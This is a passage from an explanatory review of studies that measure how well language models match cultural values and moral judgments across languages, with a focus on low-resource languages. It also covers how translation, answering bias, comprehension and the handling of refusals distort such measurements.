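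The models were also poor at identifying which societies are stricter. For a given scenario, the correlation between their estimates and survey averages across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. They were much better at estimating which behaviours people within a single society find worse, with a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 across its 150 scenarios. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing but 0.07 for talking, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in conduct that some consider vulgar.

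Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios in the survey languages of 16 societies: Arabic (Algeria and Saudi Arabia), Portuguese (Brazil), Chinese, Persian, Hebrew, Spanish (Mexico), Kinyarwanda (Rwanda), French, German, Greek, Japanese, Polish, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese. Kinyarwanda is the only clearly low-resource one, and the published results pool all 16 societies.

| Model | Ratio of variation, English | Ratio of variation, local language | Share of shortfall removed | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
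|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 23% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 53% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 69% | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 22% | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Prompting in local languages removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall, which is the distance between a model's ratio and 1. But larger differences between societies are not necessarily more accurate. The variation in Claude Opus 4.6's answers doubled, while their correlation with the survey rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. The average error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points on the five-point range, and for three of the four models the uncertainty interval includes zero improvement.

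A smaller crossed experiment suggests that much of the extra variation came from changing the language along with the country. Eriksson and colleagues asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When GPT-5.4 rated all four societies in the same language, its ratio stayed between 0.26 and 0.48, close to the 0.36 it had in English. When it rated each society in that society's own language, the ratio rose to 0.75. A likely reason is that the model uses the rating scale somewhat differently in Turkish than in German, which would look like a difference between Turks and Germans when each society is rated in its own language. The same effect could distort any comparison that pairs each country with one language, which includes nearly all the survey studies.

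The study tested whether the new differences pointed in the right direction by measuring how much of the surveyed differences the estimates recovered, on a scale where 1 means all of them. Switching from English to each society's own language changed this score by −0.07, 0.16, 0.00 and 0.05 in the four models. None of these changes is clearly larger than its margin of error.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner test, because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. Any difference between a model's answers for the two must come from its knowledge of the countries, not the wording. On the same measure, the models scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, so they did not recover the difference between the countries in either language, even though the prompts named the country. The models may do no better with prompts in Swahili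 or Hausa, which are also spoken in more than one country.

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. In three models, these ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. But the models' ratings were not especially close to those Americans gave in the survey. Among the 90 surveyed societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in similarity, depending on the model.

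The models made smaller errors for societies with a higher Human Development Index, the United Nations' measure of income, education and life expectancy (the correlation between index and error ranged from −0.52 to −0.77). Much of this relationship may come from two properties of the survey ratings rather than from models knowing less about poorer countries. First, the survey averages varied more across scenarios in more developed societies. The models' estimates varied even more, so they automatically fit those societies better. Second, developed societies' ratings were closer to the average of all societies. After adjustment for both properties, most of the relationship disappeared, and in GPT-5.4 it changed sign. But development and the spread of ratings are so closely correlated (0.71) that these data are not enough to fully separate their effects.

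Another weakness of the survey is that about 70% of respondents were students. This probably does not explain the models' poor results. When Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students and compared its answers with the students' own, the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30.

### Models built for India

If the problem is too little local text, training a model on more of it should help. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing six Indic models, which were trained or adapted for Indian languages, with six global ones. The Indic models were Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra, and the global ones included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 3.1. All except GPT-4o are fairly small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

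In one test, Agarwal and colleagues placed the models on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which reduces ten World Values Survey questions to two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. Each country is a point on the map, and they computed a point for each model from 100 replies per question. With plain English prompts, the United States was closer to India than any Indic model was.

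Asking the Indic models to answer as an average Indian moved them only 6% closer to India, compared with about 20% for the global models. Asking the questions in Hindi moved the Indic models 18% closer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the Hindi result to a general shift towards the United States that happened to reduce the distance to India.

A second test used 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indian and American opinion differ. Similarity is again 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. The cultural alignment differential of a model on a question is

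CAD = Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)

A positive value means that the model is closer to Indian opinion. The Jensen-Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, so this difference can never exceed the distance between the two populations. The normalized version divides by that maximum:

nCAD = CAD / (1 − Sim(India, US))

The nCAD runs from −1 (fully American) to +1 (fully Indian). A CAD of −0.1 gives an nCAD of −0.25 when the similarity between the two countries is 0.6, and −0.125 when it is 0.2.

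No model leaned significantly towards India under plain English prompts. Sarvam-M averaged −0.22, further towards the United States than Mistral 3.1, the model it was built on. On one question, whether military rule is a good way to govern the country, 30% of Indian respondents answered "very good" and 17% "very bad". Among Americans, 63% chose "very bad", and Sarvam-M gave that option 98%. These rounded figures give Sarvam-M an nCAD of about −0.7 on the question.

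On the same question, a model that gave all five recorded responses (the four options and refusal) equal probability would score far higher, about +0.6, because Indian responses are spread widely and American ones are not. Random answers can therefore look like Indian opinion on questions like this, which makes scores near zero hard to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues found such scores for three Indic models on the unnormalized measure.

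Hindi prompts had little effect. Translating the question raised the Indic models' average nCAD by 0.04, and translating the instructions as well raised it by 0.06. Two models, Aryabhatta and Gajendra, then leaned significantly towards India, but only by 7% and 4% of the maximum. If small models also answer more randomly in Hindi, that randomness alone could produce leanings of that size.

The researchers could use full Hindi prompts here because they read the probabilities of the permitted options directly. For the cultural map, the models had to write an answer in the right format, and most followed Hindi instructions so poorly that Agarwal and colleagues dropped the full Hindi condition.

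They also tested factual knowledge of customs with 46 questions about India and 20 about the United States. Four of the Indic models grew out of global models in the same study, so the effect of the additional training is visible directly:

| Base model → Indic model | Correct on India | Correct on the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
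| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Only Aryabhatta improved on the questions about India, by roughly one out of 46. The training did not reliably add knowledge of Indian customs, and in Gajendra it seems to have displaced some. All four models were adapted from existing ones, so the comparison is weaker evidence of what large-scale training on Indian text from the start could achieve.

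### Why answers might default to English

One plausible cause of English-like defaults is the share of English in the training text. If most of the text about marriage or authority is in English, the opinions common in it will be the model's most probable answers in any language. But the amount of text in a language does not fully explain the defaults. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn note that Llama 3.1's developer fine-tuned it for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese, yet its answers matched the Netherlands and Japan much better than India and Brazil. What the text is about may matter more than its language. Hindi text can teach a model grammar and vocabulary without containing much about what Indians think of military rule. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure of the Indic models to a shortage of text grounded in Indian culture, especially in the first and largest stage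 of training.

Preference tuning is another possible explanation. In this later stage of training, developers adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer or that follow the developer's written rules. If the raters work mostly in English, their preferences may carry over to other languages. In an earlier study that Bulté and Rigouts Terryn review, Santurkar and colleagues found that models tuned on human feedback matched the American public less closely than other models did. That fits a default closer to an idea of America than to Americans' actual views. The default is harder to attribute to American developers in particular, because the Chinese and European models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* showed much the same pattern. Testing the same model before and after preference tuning, in several languages, would show how much this stage contributes.

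The cause may also lie in how models process other languages internally. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 non-English prompts with a single correct next word and decoded the model's intermediate layers, the successive steps of its computation. In the middle layers, the English version of the correct word was more probable than the version in the prompt's language, which became more probable only near the final layer. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found a similar pattern in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences for words that carry meaning. They also steered the models' output more effectively with internal signals derived from English than with those derived from the language of the text.

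If a model forms the content of an answer in a representation close to English, it could repeat an opinion common in English text when it answers in the local language. The evidence for this is indirect, because both studies examined language processing in general, not survey answers, and an English word in a middle layer may stand for a concept that several languages share. The languages they studied also have plenty of text, so the results are weak evidence of how a model processes Hausa or Amharic.

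In low-resource languages, a model may answer questions about the local culture better in English than in the local language. The BLEnD benchmark, which Myung, Lee and colleagues released in 2024, asks about everyday life, such as food and holidays, in 16 countries and regions and 13 languages, including Hausa, Amharic, Assamese and Sundanese. Models answered better in the local language when that language had a medium or large amount of text, but better in English when it had little. This resembles the invented model that knows local opinion but reads the language badly. BLEnD tests facts rather than values, and its first results come from models more than two years old. If the pattern holds for values in current models, answers to Hausa prompts will understate what a model knows about Hausa speakers' views, though they will still show what those speakers get when they ask in Hausa.

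## Moral dilemmas posed in many languages

In a survey, a model rates how important or acceptable something is on a scale. In a moral dilemma, it must choose what someone should do when two values conflict. Researchers infer the model's values from the pattern of its choices across many dilemmas, and compare that pattern across languages or with people's choices. Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about low-resource languages, largely because they measured different things.

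### Trolley problems in 107 languages

The Moral Machine was a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) turned its scenarios into a test for language models called MultiTP. They wrote 460 short scenarios in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and gave them to 19 models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o Mini and several sizes of Llama. The human answers are about 40 million judgments from the website, covering 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each.

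Most scenarios contrast two groups on a single trait. A model's preference on that trait is the share of scenarios in which it spares humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, or people of higher status over those of lower status. The misalignment score is the distance between the model's six shares and the human ones:

misalignment = √( Σ (model's share − people's share)² )

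with the sum running over the six traits. It is 0 for a perfect match and √6, or about 2.45, for the worst possible one. Averaged over languages by number of speakers, the scores ran from 0.55 for Llama 3.1 70B to 1.45 for GPT-4o Mini. GPT-4 scored 0.81.

To test whether models are more misaligned in low-resource languages, Jin and colleagues correlated each model's misalignment in a language with the language's number of speakers. The correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, and none was significant. In Llama 3.1 70B, misalignment was 0.51 in Hindi, 0.58 in English, 0.54 in Malayalam and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Jin and colleagues conclude that the models show no bias against low-resource languages.

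But a language such as Hausa can have many speakers and very little text. The result shows that models do about equally well in widely and less widely spoken languages. It is weak evidence about how they do in languages with little text. Repeating the calculation with each language's share of websites would test that better.

### The Defining Issues Test in Hindi and Swahili

Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, used the Defining Issues Test, a psychological test that scores the reasons behind a choice. It is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops from self-interest, through respect for rules and social norms, to abstract principles such as justice and individual rights. In one dilemma, a software engineer can either fix a bug that threatens customers' privacy or keep his promise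 to officiate at his best friend's wedding. The respondent says what the engineer should do, or that it is impossible to decide, and then ranks the four most important of 12 considerations.

Each consideration belongs to a stage of Kohlberg's theory. The first choice earns 40 points for its stage, the second 30, the third 20 and the fourth 10. The main result, the P-score, is the total for the two highest stages. If only a respondent's first and third choices belong to those stages, the P-score is 40 + 20 = 60.

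The study put nine dilemmas to three models in six languages, with these average P-scores:

| Model | English | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Swahili | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.7 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 49.4 | 47.4 | 42.4 |
| ChatGPT | 48.1 | 51.2 | 42.3 | 45.3 | 39.1 | 25.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 48.9 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 30.3 | not tested |

Every model scored lowest in Hindi or Swahili. Khandelwal and colleagues report that ChatGPT did no better in Hindi than a respondent who picks considerations at random. Such a respondent's P-score equals, on average, the percentage of considerations that belong to the two highest stages.

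ChatGPT's published Hindi average of 25.6 is too low, however. The results table has no Hindi score for one of the nine dilemmas, and the average is the sum of the other eight scores divided by nine, which counts the missing score as zero. Dividing by eight gives 28.8, which is still the lowest score in the table.

GPT-4's gap was smaller and depended on the dilemma. When asked whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, GPT-4 scored 64.0 in English and 27.0 in Hindi. On two other dilemmas, no model's scores in other languages differed significantly from its English score.

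Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a model's choices in Hindi and Swahili are either random or translations of the choice it would make in English. Survey studies also struggle to separate noise from an English-like default. Llama 2 Chat sometimes replied in English to Swahili prompts, which fits the second possibility, but it did the same for Chinese prompts.

### Why the two studies disagree

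A model that understands the dilemmas poorly can appear well aligned on MultiTP's score. Suppose that 70% of people make the same choice on each of the six traits. A model that always makes the majority choice differs from the human rate by 0.3 on every trait, which gives a misalignment of 0.3 × √6 = 0.73. A model that chooses at random with equal odds differs by 0.2 on every trait and scores 0.49, better than any of the 19 models.

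Many models have extreme preferences. GPT-4o Mini spared humans over pets every time, and its overall misalignment is 1.45, which is worse than choosing at random would score against any human population (at most 0.5 × √6 = 1.22). If such a model understood Hausa badly, some of its choices would become random, which would move the share of times it spares each group towards one half and could lower its misalignment. Alignment is already weak in English, so low-resource languages have little room to score worse, and noise could make them score better.

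A choice between two groups also hides misunderstanding, because a model that has not understood the scenario can still name one of them. The Defining Issues Test is more demanding because the model has to read a longer story and 12 considerations, then compare and rank four of the considerations. A model with a weak grasp of Hindi can make many more errors, which pull its P-score towards the random level. For most models, that level is below their English score.

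But the P-score measures values as well as competence, so a lower score is not necessarily an error. The test ranks abstract principles above social norms, so a respondent who understands everything but gives more weight to duty or community also scores lower. ChatGPT's considerations in Hindi were mainly about personal interests, while Llama 2 Chat's in Swahili were mainly about maintaining norms. The Swahili pattern could in principle reflect Swahili speakers' values, but Khandelwal and colleagues have no answers from Swahili speakers to compare it with, only the range of scores typical of adults in general.

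A different weakness of MultiTP is that its human answers came from volunteers who found a website, whereas survey interviewers seek out their respondents. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) lists the ten languages the site supported, none of which is low-resource: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Visitors from Nigeria or Sri Lanka therefore had to answer in English or another of these languages. Language can affect such choices. Khandelwal and colleagues review research that found people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read a dilemma in a foreign language.

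The website's data also describe countries rather than speakers of particular languages. Jin and colleagues' list linking countries to languages matches Nigeria with English, Hausa and Yoruba, so all three languages share one set of human answers. It matches Ethiopia only with Oromo, which is not among the 107 languages, and gives no country for Amharic.

### Dilemmas written in each language

A fairer comparison would use dilemmas and judgments from speakers of each language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this with an existing dataset, UniMoral. Its 2026 revision tests 13 publicly downloadable models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. UniMoral supplies 194 dilemmas per language, each with the choice most of that language's respondents made.

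The score is weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a model is right when it picks an option with what share of that option's cases it finds. The reported scores were 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Farid and colleagues argue that translation cannot explain this gap, since no one translated these dilemmas.

The Hindi score of 0.32 is below the score of about 0.5 expected from random guessing between two options. A model that gave the same answer to every dilemma would score 0.33 if the majority choices were evenly split between the two options. The Hindi score could therefore come from a model that favours one answer whatever the dilemma, or from replies that match neither option. In both cases, the model would not be responding to the dilemma, and the score would not measure its values in Hindi.

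The dilemmas also differ between languages because they were written locally. If the Hindi ones divide people more evenly, the majority choice is harder to predict, even for a model that understands Hindi perfectly. A crossed test, giving the same models the Hindi dilemmas in English and the English ones in Hindi, would show whether the difficulty lies in the dilemmas or in the language, although it would reintroduce translation.

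Farid and colleagues also examined how the best-performing model, Qwen3.5-27B, explained its choices. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified the explanations by ethical theory, and an expert checked 40 of them. Qwen reasoned mostly from consequences in five languages, but in Hindi it more often appealed to duty. The researchers call this broadly consistent with research on South Asian norms. But models agreed least with local respondents in Hindi, so an explanation that fits local norms is weak evidence that the choice matches what local people would choose. The researchers also found no significant association between respondents' own moral values and the models' choices in Hindi, Arabic or Chinese.

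### Accuracy against English labels

*Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) translated 2,170 scenarios from English into Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Indonesian and scored five older models on whether they gave the expected answer. It counts Vietnamese as low-resource, although the language's share of the web is well above the 0.1% threshold.

GPT-4's accuracy on single-sentence scenarios was 96.5% in English and 86.7% in Vietnamese. It was 88.1% in Chinese, which has far more text than Vietnamese, so most of the gap is between English and the other languages rather than between high- and low-resource languages. Smaller models did worse, with Llama 3 8B falling from 88.3% in English to 65.2% in Vietnamese and 63.0% in Indonesian.

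Zhou and colleagues write that longer scenarios particularly harm low-resource languages. Their own figures give mixed support:

| Model | English lead over Vietnamese, sentences | Paragraphs | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 points | 4.2 points | 5.5 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.2 points | 5.7 points | 29.5 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.8 points | 4.2 points | 6.7 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.1 points | 13.9 points | 11.4 points |
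| Mixtral 8x7B | 17.4 points | 10.9 points | 36.1 points |

The gap narrowed from sentences to paragraphs in all five models. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral were the only models in which it was widest for documents. Mixtral's accuracy on Vietnamese documents was 27.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three answer choices.

These scores cannot show whether a model reflects Vietnamese values, because the correct answers came with the English datasets. A model would lose points for giving the typical Vietnamese judgment wherever it differed from the English one. Many of the scenarios are clear enough that most people everywhere would probably agree, and on those a wrong answer suggests poor comprehension. When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on labelled Vietnamese scenarios, its accuracy on Vietnamese paragraphs rose from 58.2% to 81.9%. Training on English scenarios raised it only to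 64.4%. The model had evidently lacked skill at the task in Vietnamese, but the training taught it to reproduce the dataset's labels, whether or not Vietnamese people would agree with them.

### Separating a judgment from a yes or a no

Many dilemma studies ask whether an act is wrong and count the yeses. The count mixes the model's judgment with any habit of saying yes or no, which may differ by language. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) separates judgment from habit in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. It uses 1.1 million replies from eight current models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6.1 sol and Qwen3.8-27B, on up to 105 short stories.

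Their method is to ask each question in opposite wordings, for example "Was what Finn did wrong?" and "Was what Finn did right?". Let q₁ be the share of replies that judge the act wrong when the question says "wrong", and q₂ the share that judge it wrong when the question says "right", where a "no" counts as "wrong". Then

judgment = (q₁ + q₂) / 2

answering bias = (q₁ − q₂) / 2

A positive bias is a leaning towards yes, and a negative one a leaning towards no. Five invented answer patterns show what the two numbers can distinguish:

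| Pattern | Yes to "wrong?" | Yes to "right?" | Judgment | Answering bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the act wrong, no habit | 90% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Same judgment, leans towards no | 80% | 0% | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Same judgment, leans towards yes | 100% | 20% | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| Always says no | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Answers at random | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Asking only whether the act was wrong would give 80% for the second pattern and 100% for the third, although the judgment is the same. If a model tended to answer no in English and yes in Hausa, its judgments would seem harsher in Hausa. The method exposes a model that always answers no, but it cannot distinguish random answers from an evenly divided judgment, so a separate test for noise is still needed.

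The models were biased towards answering no, although the usual worry is that models agree with everything. On plain questions, the bias was negative in all 48 combinations of model and language and averaged −0.11. Its size varied widely between combinations, so researchers cannot measure it in English and subtract that figure from results in other languages.

Negative questions cause a larger problem. To "Do you not agree?", a Japanese "hai" (yes) normally confirms that the speaker does not agree, while an English "yes" can mean that the speaker does or does not. Huang and colleagues told models to start with yes or no, then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge the whole sentence. The opening word conflicted with the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones, and follow-up checks mostly supported the reading of the whole sentence. They recommend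 scoring the whole sentence, or asking the model to choose between two full statements in both wordings and both orders.

With these answering habits removed, judgments depended more on the model than on the language. Judgments across stories correlated at 0.88 on average between two languages in the same model, and at 0.81 between two models in the same language. The study does not compare the models' answers with those of each language's speakers, so the consistency across languages could reflect a shared view or an English-like default. None of its six languages is low-resource, so the size of the answering bias in Hausa, Swahili or Amharic remains unknown. The bias also matters for earlier results. For some scenarios, Farid and colleagues told models to answer 1 if an act was clearly wrong and 0 if it was not, so a bias towards either digit in Hindi would lower the Hindi score.

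### Checking whether the model understood

Researchers can directly check whether the model understood the story by asking it, in the same language, a factual question with only one right answer, such as which group will die if the car drives on. Opposite wordings do not test this understanding. If the model answers the factual question correctly in Hausa but makes a different moral choice than in English, the difference is more likely to concern values. A wrong answer makes the model's moral choice hard to interpret.

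A simple model shows how such a question can correct a result. Suppose that a model understands a share c of the scenarios and guesses evenly between two options in the rest. Let f be the share of factual questions it answers correctly, p its real preference for sparing the larger group, and o the preference the researcher observes:

f = c + (1 − c)/2, so c = 2f − 1

o = c × p + (1 − c)/2

In English, the model answers every factual question correctly and spares the larger group 90% of the time. In the local language, it answers 60% of the factual questions correctly and spares the larger group 58% of the time. An f of 0.6 means that it understood only a fifth of the scenarios. Solving for p gives (0.58 − 0.40)/0.2 = 0.9, the same preference as in English, even though the 58% alone makes the model look almost indifferent to the number of lives. If it had answered 98% of the factual questions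 correctly, the 58% would be close to its real preference.

The correction assumes that the factual question is as hard as the dilemma and that guesses do not favour one option. It is also imprecise when comprehension is poor. When c is 0.2, for example, it multiplies any sampling error in the observed share by five. Below some level of comprehension, it is safer to report that the model could not answer.

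The Defining Issues Test has a built-in check of this kind. Some of the 12 considerations are irrelevant to the dilemma, and a careful reader should rarely choose them. Someone who picks four at random will include any given one a third of the time. Khandelwal and colleagues note that these irrelevant items can indicate how attentive a respondent is, but leave them out of the analysis. Counting how often each model chose them in Hindi and Swahili would show how much of the lower P-score comes from poor reading.

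Scenarios with an obvious answer offer a rougher check. In MultiTP, Llama 3.1 70B always spared humans over pets in most languages. The exceptions were 24 languages, most of which have little text, including Hausa, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba, Shona and Somali, but also Dutch. The model's average across all languages was 87.1%. If that average weights languages equally and the other groups were at 100%, these 24 averaged about 43%, which is close to chance. The model is unlikely to have learned a special regard for pets from text in those languages. Noise is a more plausible explanation, though poor translation could have the same effect.

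Even in high-resource languages, a model can appear to have a clear preference because it misread the question. In the tests of Jin and colleagues, Llama 3 70B spared the larger group 83.2% of the time and was among the models closest to human choices. Vida and colleagues also tested Llama 3 on Moral Machine scenarios and found that it preferred to save fewer people. Jin and colleagues ended their prompt with the words "it should save", so the model named the survivors. Vida and colleagues had the model type the number of the group the car would hit. If the model took the number to mean the group to save, it would seem to have the opposite of its real preference. The studies differ in other ways, but asking the model who dies if the answer is 1 would test this explanation in any language.

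## Refusals, invalid answers and replies in the wrong form

When a model often fails to give a usable answer, the rule for handling these failures can change its alignment score more than a real difference in values would.

### Four kinds of unusable reply

*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) reports refusals such as "As an AI, I do not have any opinion on this proposition."

Invalid answers are mainly either coherent replies in the wrong format or incoherent text. A coherent reply, such as an essay that argues for both sides, suggests that the model interpreted the question correctly but did not follow the format. Incoherent text, in which the model repeats the question, breaks off or strings words together without meaning, suggests that it cannot use the language.

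A model may also answer a Hausa question in English. If the reply contains a clear choice, a person can still score it, but a program that searches for the Hausa word for "agree" will miss it.

### One hundred items under different scoring rules

Suppose a researcher asks two models 100 two-option questions and counts how often each model picks the option that most speakers of the language chose. Model A gives 60 usable answers, of which 45 match the majority. Model B answers all 100 questions and matches the majority on 60.

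| Rule for unusable replies | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 45/60 = 75% | 60% |
| Count them as wrong | 45/100 = 45% | 60% |
| Assign each to an option at random | (45 + 20)/100 = 65% on average | 60% |
| Assign each to the first option, which is the majority's choice on 32 of the 40 items | (45 + 32)/100 = 77% | 60% |

Model A scores higher than model B under three of the four rules and much lower under the fourth. Counting unusable replies as wrong shows how often a user would get the majority's answer, but it treats a refusal as disagreement. Dropping unusable replies gives a sound estimate of agreement only if the model would have agreed as often on the items it failed to answer as on those it answered. Without that assumption, model A's agreement across all 100 items could be anywhere from 45% to 85%.

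Refusals are often spread unevenly. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer a survey about abortion as 627 invented women. Llama 3.1 8B failed to complete the survey at least once in three runs for 61.2% of the women with less than a high-school education, but for only 4.2% of those with some college. Dropping its refusals would leave a much better educated sample than the researchers designed.

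### A test of Sri Lankan values

Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) report accuracy and invalid answers separately for English and Sinhala, the most widely spoken language of Sri Lanka, in *LKValues*. They first assembled 51 candidate values from the World Values Survey, Hofstede's module, an online political questionnaire and the suggestions of seven chatbots, then asked about these values in an online survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English. The survey had 205 respondents, too few for precise percentages, and 162 of them were Sinhalese.

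The researchers kept the 40 values that more than half of the respondents endorsed. Respect for elders had the most support, at 97.4%. Democracy (10.7%) and opposition to corruption (7.9%) fell far below the threshold. These low figures may partly reflect how the questions were worded. Many respondents rated "political freedom" unimportant when asked about it directly, but supported it more strongly when a question described a concrete situation.

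The test has 1,000 items, each with a question and two statements. The model must reply with A, B, BOTH or 0, depending on which statements are justifiable. *SinhalaMMLU*, by Pramodya, Nelki and colleagues, contains more than 7,000 questions in line with the Sri Lankan school curriculum, and Muthugala and colleagues adapted 491 of them for the test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro generated the other 509 items under human supervision. Sri Lankan students checked the items and were told to judge by typical social expectations, not their own preferences. The survey respondents never answered these items, so a model's accuracy measures agreement with an answer key, not with a surveyed population.

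Every model received the items in both languages and under two prompts. One told it to answer as a Sri Lankan, following "Sinhalese Buddhist customs", and the other to follow universal human values. Each accuracy below is the mean over the two prompts and counts invalid answers as wrong.

| Model | English accuracy | Sinhala accuracy | Invalid answers, both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.1% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
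| Kimi-K2 | 91.9% | 93.1% | 0.03% |
| Grok-4.3 | 92.1% | 91.7% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.2% | 89.7% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.4% | 63.9% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.4% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Command-R | 71.1% | 28.6% | 0.04% |
| Tiny-Aya-Global | 43.1% | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| Tiny-Aya-Fire | 35.2% | 10.9% | 22.1% |

Valid answers are not always meaningful, so a study that reports only how many answers were invalid can miss other problems. Command-R nearly always gave a permitted label, but its Sinhala accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four labels. Qwen3-8B also kept to the format, but in Sinhala it often answered BOTH when only one statement was justifiable.

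The rate of invalid answers also doesn't reliably show which language a model performs better in. Tiny-Aya-Global, a small multilingual model, gave invalid answers more often in English (25.8%) than in Sinhala (9.0%), but its accuracy was far higher in English.

### How much of the improvement was format

Muthugala and colleagues then tried to teach three small models Sri Lankan values. They used news articles to produce about 150,000 short explanations of how a situation supports a value, translated them into Sinhala by machine, and trained the models on most of them, together with 50,000 general Sinhala examples. They trained one model, Qwen3.5-4B, both by adjusting all its parameters and with LoRA, which uses less compute by training only a small set of added parameters. They trained the other two only with LoRA.

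Full training reduced Qwen3.5-4B's invalid answers across both languages from 18.2% to zero and raised its Sinhala accuracy from 49.1% to 80.1%. Most of this gain disappears if accuracy is calculated on valid answers only, by dividing it by the share of valid answers:

| Model | Invalid in Sinhala | Sinhala accuracy, invalid counted as wrong | Sinhala accuracy, valid answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
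| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 34.5% | 49.1% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, full training | 0.0% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 0.4% | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 25.5% | 56.3% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 1.6% | 73.5% | 74.7% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, before training | 0.0% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, LoRA | 0.0% | 40.8% | 40.8% |

On valid answers alone, full training improved Qwen3.5-4B by about 5 points instead of 31, and it did not improve Qwen3.5-9B. The training mainly taught these models to reply with a label, which is useful but is not evidence that they came to share more of Sri Lankans' values.

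The 75% is doubtful. In English, about 74% of the untrained Qwen3.5-4B's valid answers were correct, but its macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four labels, was only 0.21. If a model always answers A and A is correct for 74% of the items, its F1 is 2 × 0.74/1.74 = 0.85 for A and zero for the other three labels, which also averages 0.21. The untrained model therefore probably answered A almost every time, which fits its most frequent error, answering A when the correct label was B. Full training raised its English accuracy to 92.5% and its macro-F1 to about 0.86, so it learned to tell the statements apart in English.

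The scoring program may have contributed to this pattern. It took the first permitted label in a reply and ignored capitalization. In a separate writing task, the untrained model began a reply with "Hmm, the user has shared a news snippet". If the program accepted the English article "a" as a label, it would have scored such a reply as A. A comparable reply in Sinhala script contains no letter "a" and would count as invalid, which would explain why the model seemed to follow the format so much better in English.

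The published rates for the three small models, before and after training, are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests these models answered only 500 items under each prompt. Comparing them with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with Gemma or Grok.

After training, Aya-Expanse got worse at choosing labels, although it gave no invalid answers in Sinhala. It often answered 0, meaning that neither statement was justifiable, when the correct label was A. But when annotators rated its written explanations, its scores rose from 5.3 to 8.8 out of 10 in English and from 1.8 to 5.4 in Sinhala. The model was trained on explanations, so it got better at writing them, but the training apparently disrupted its choice of labels. Aya-Expanse therefore seems to move towards Sri Lankan values if researchers score its explanations, and away from them if they score its labels.

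### Competence in Sinhala and agreement with Sri Lankans

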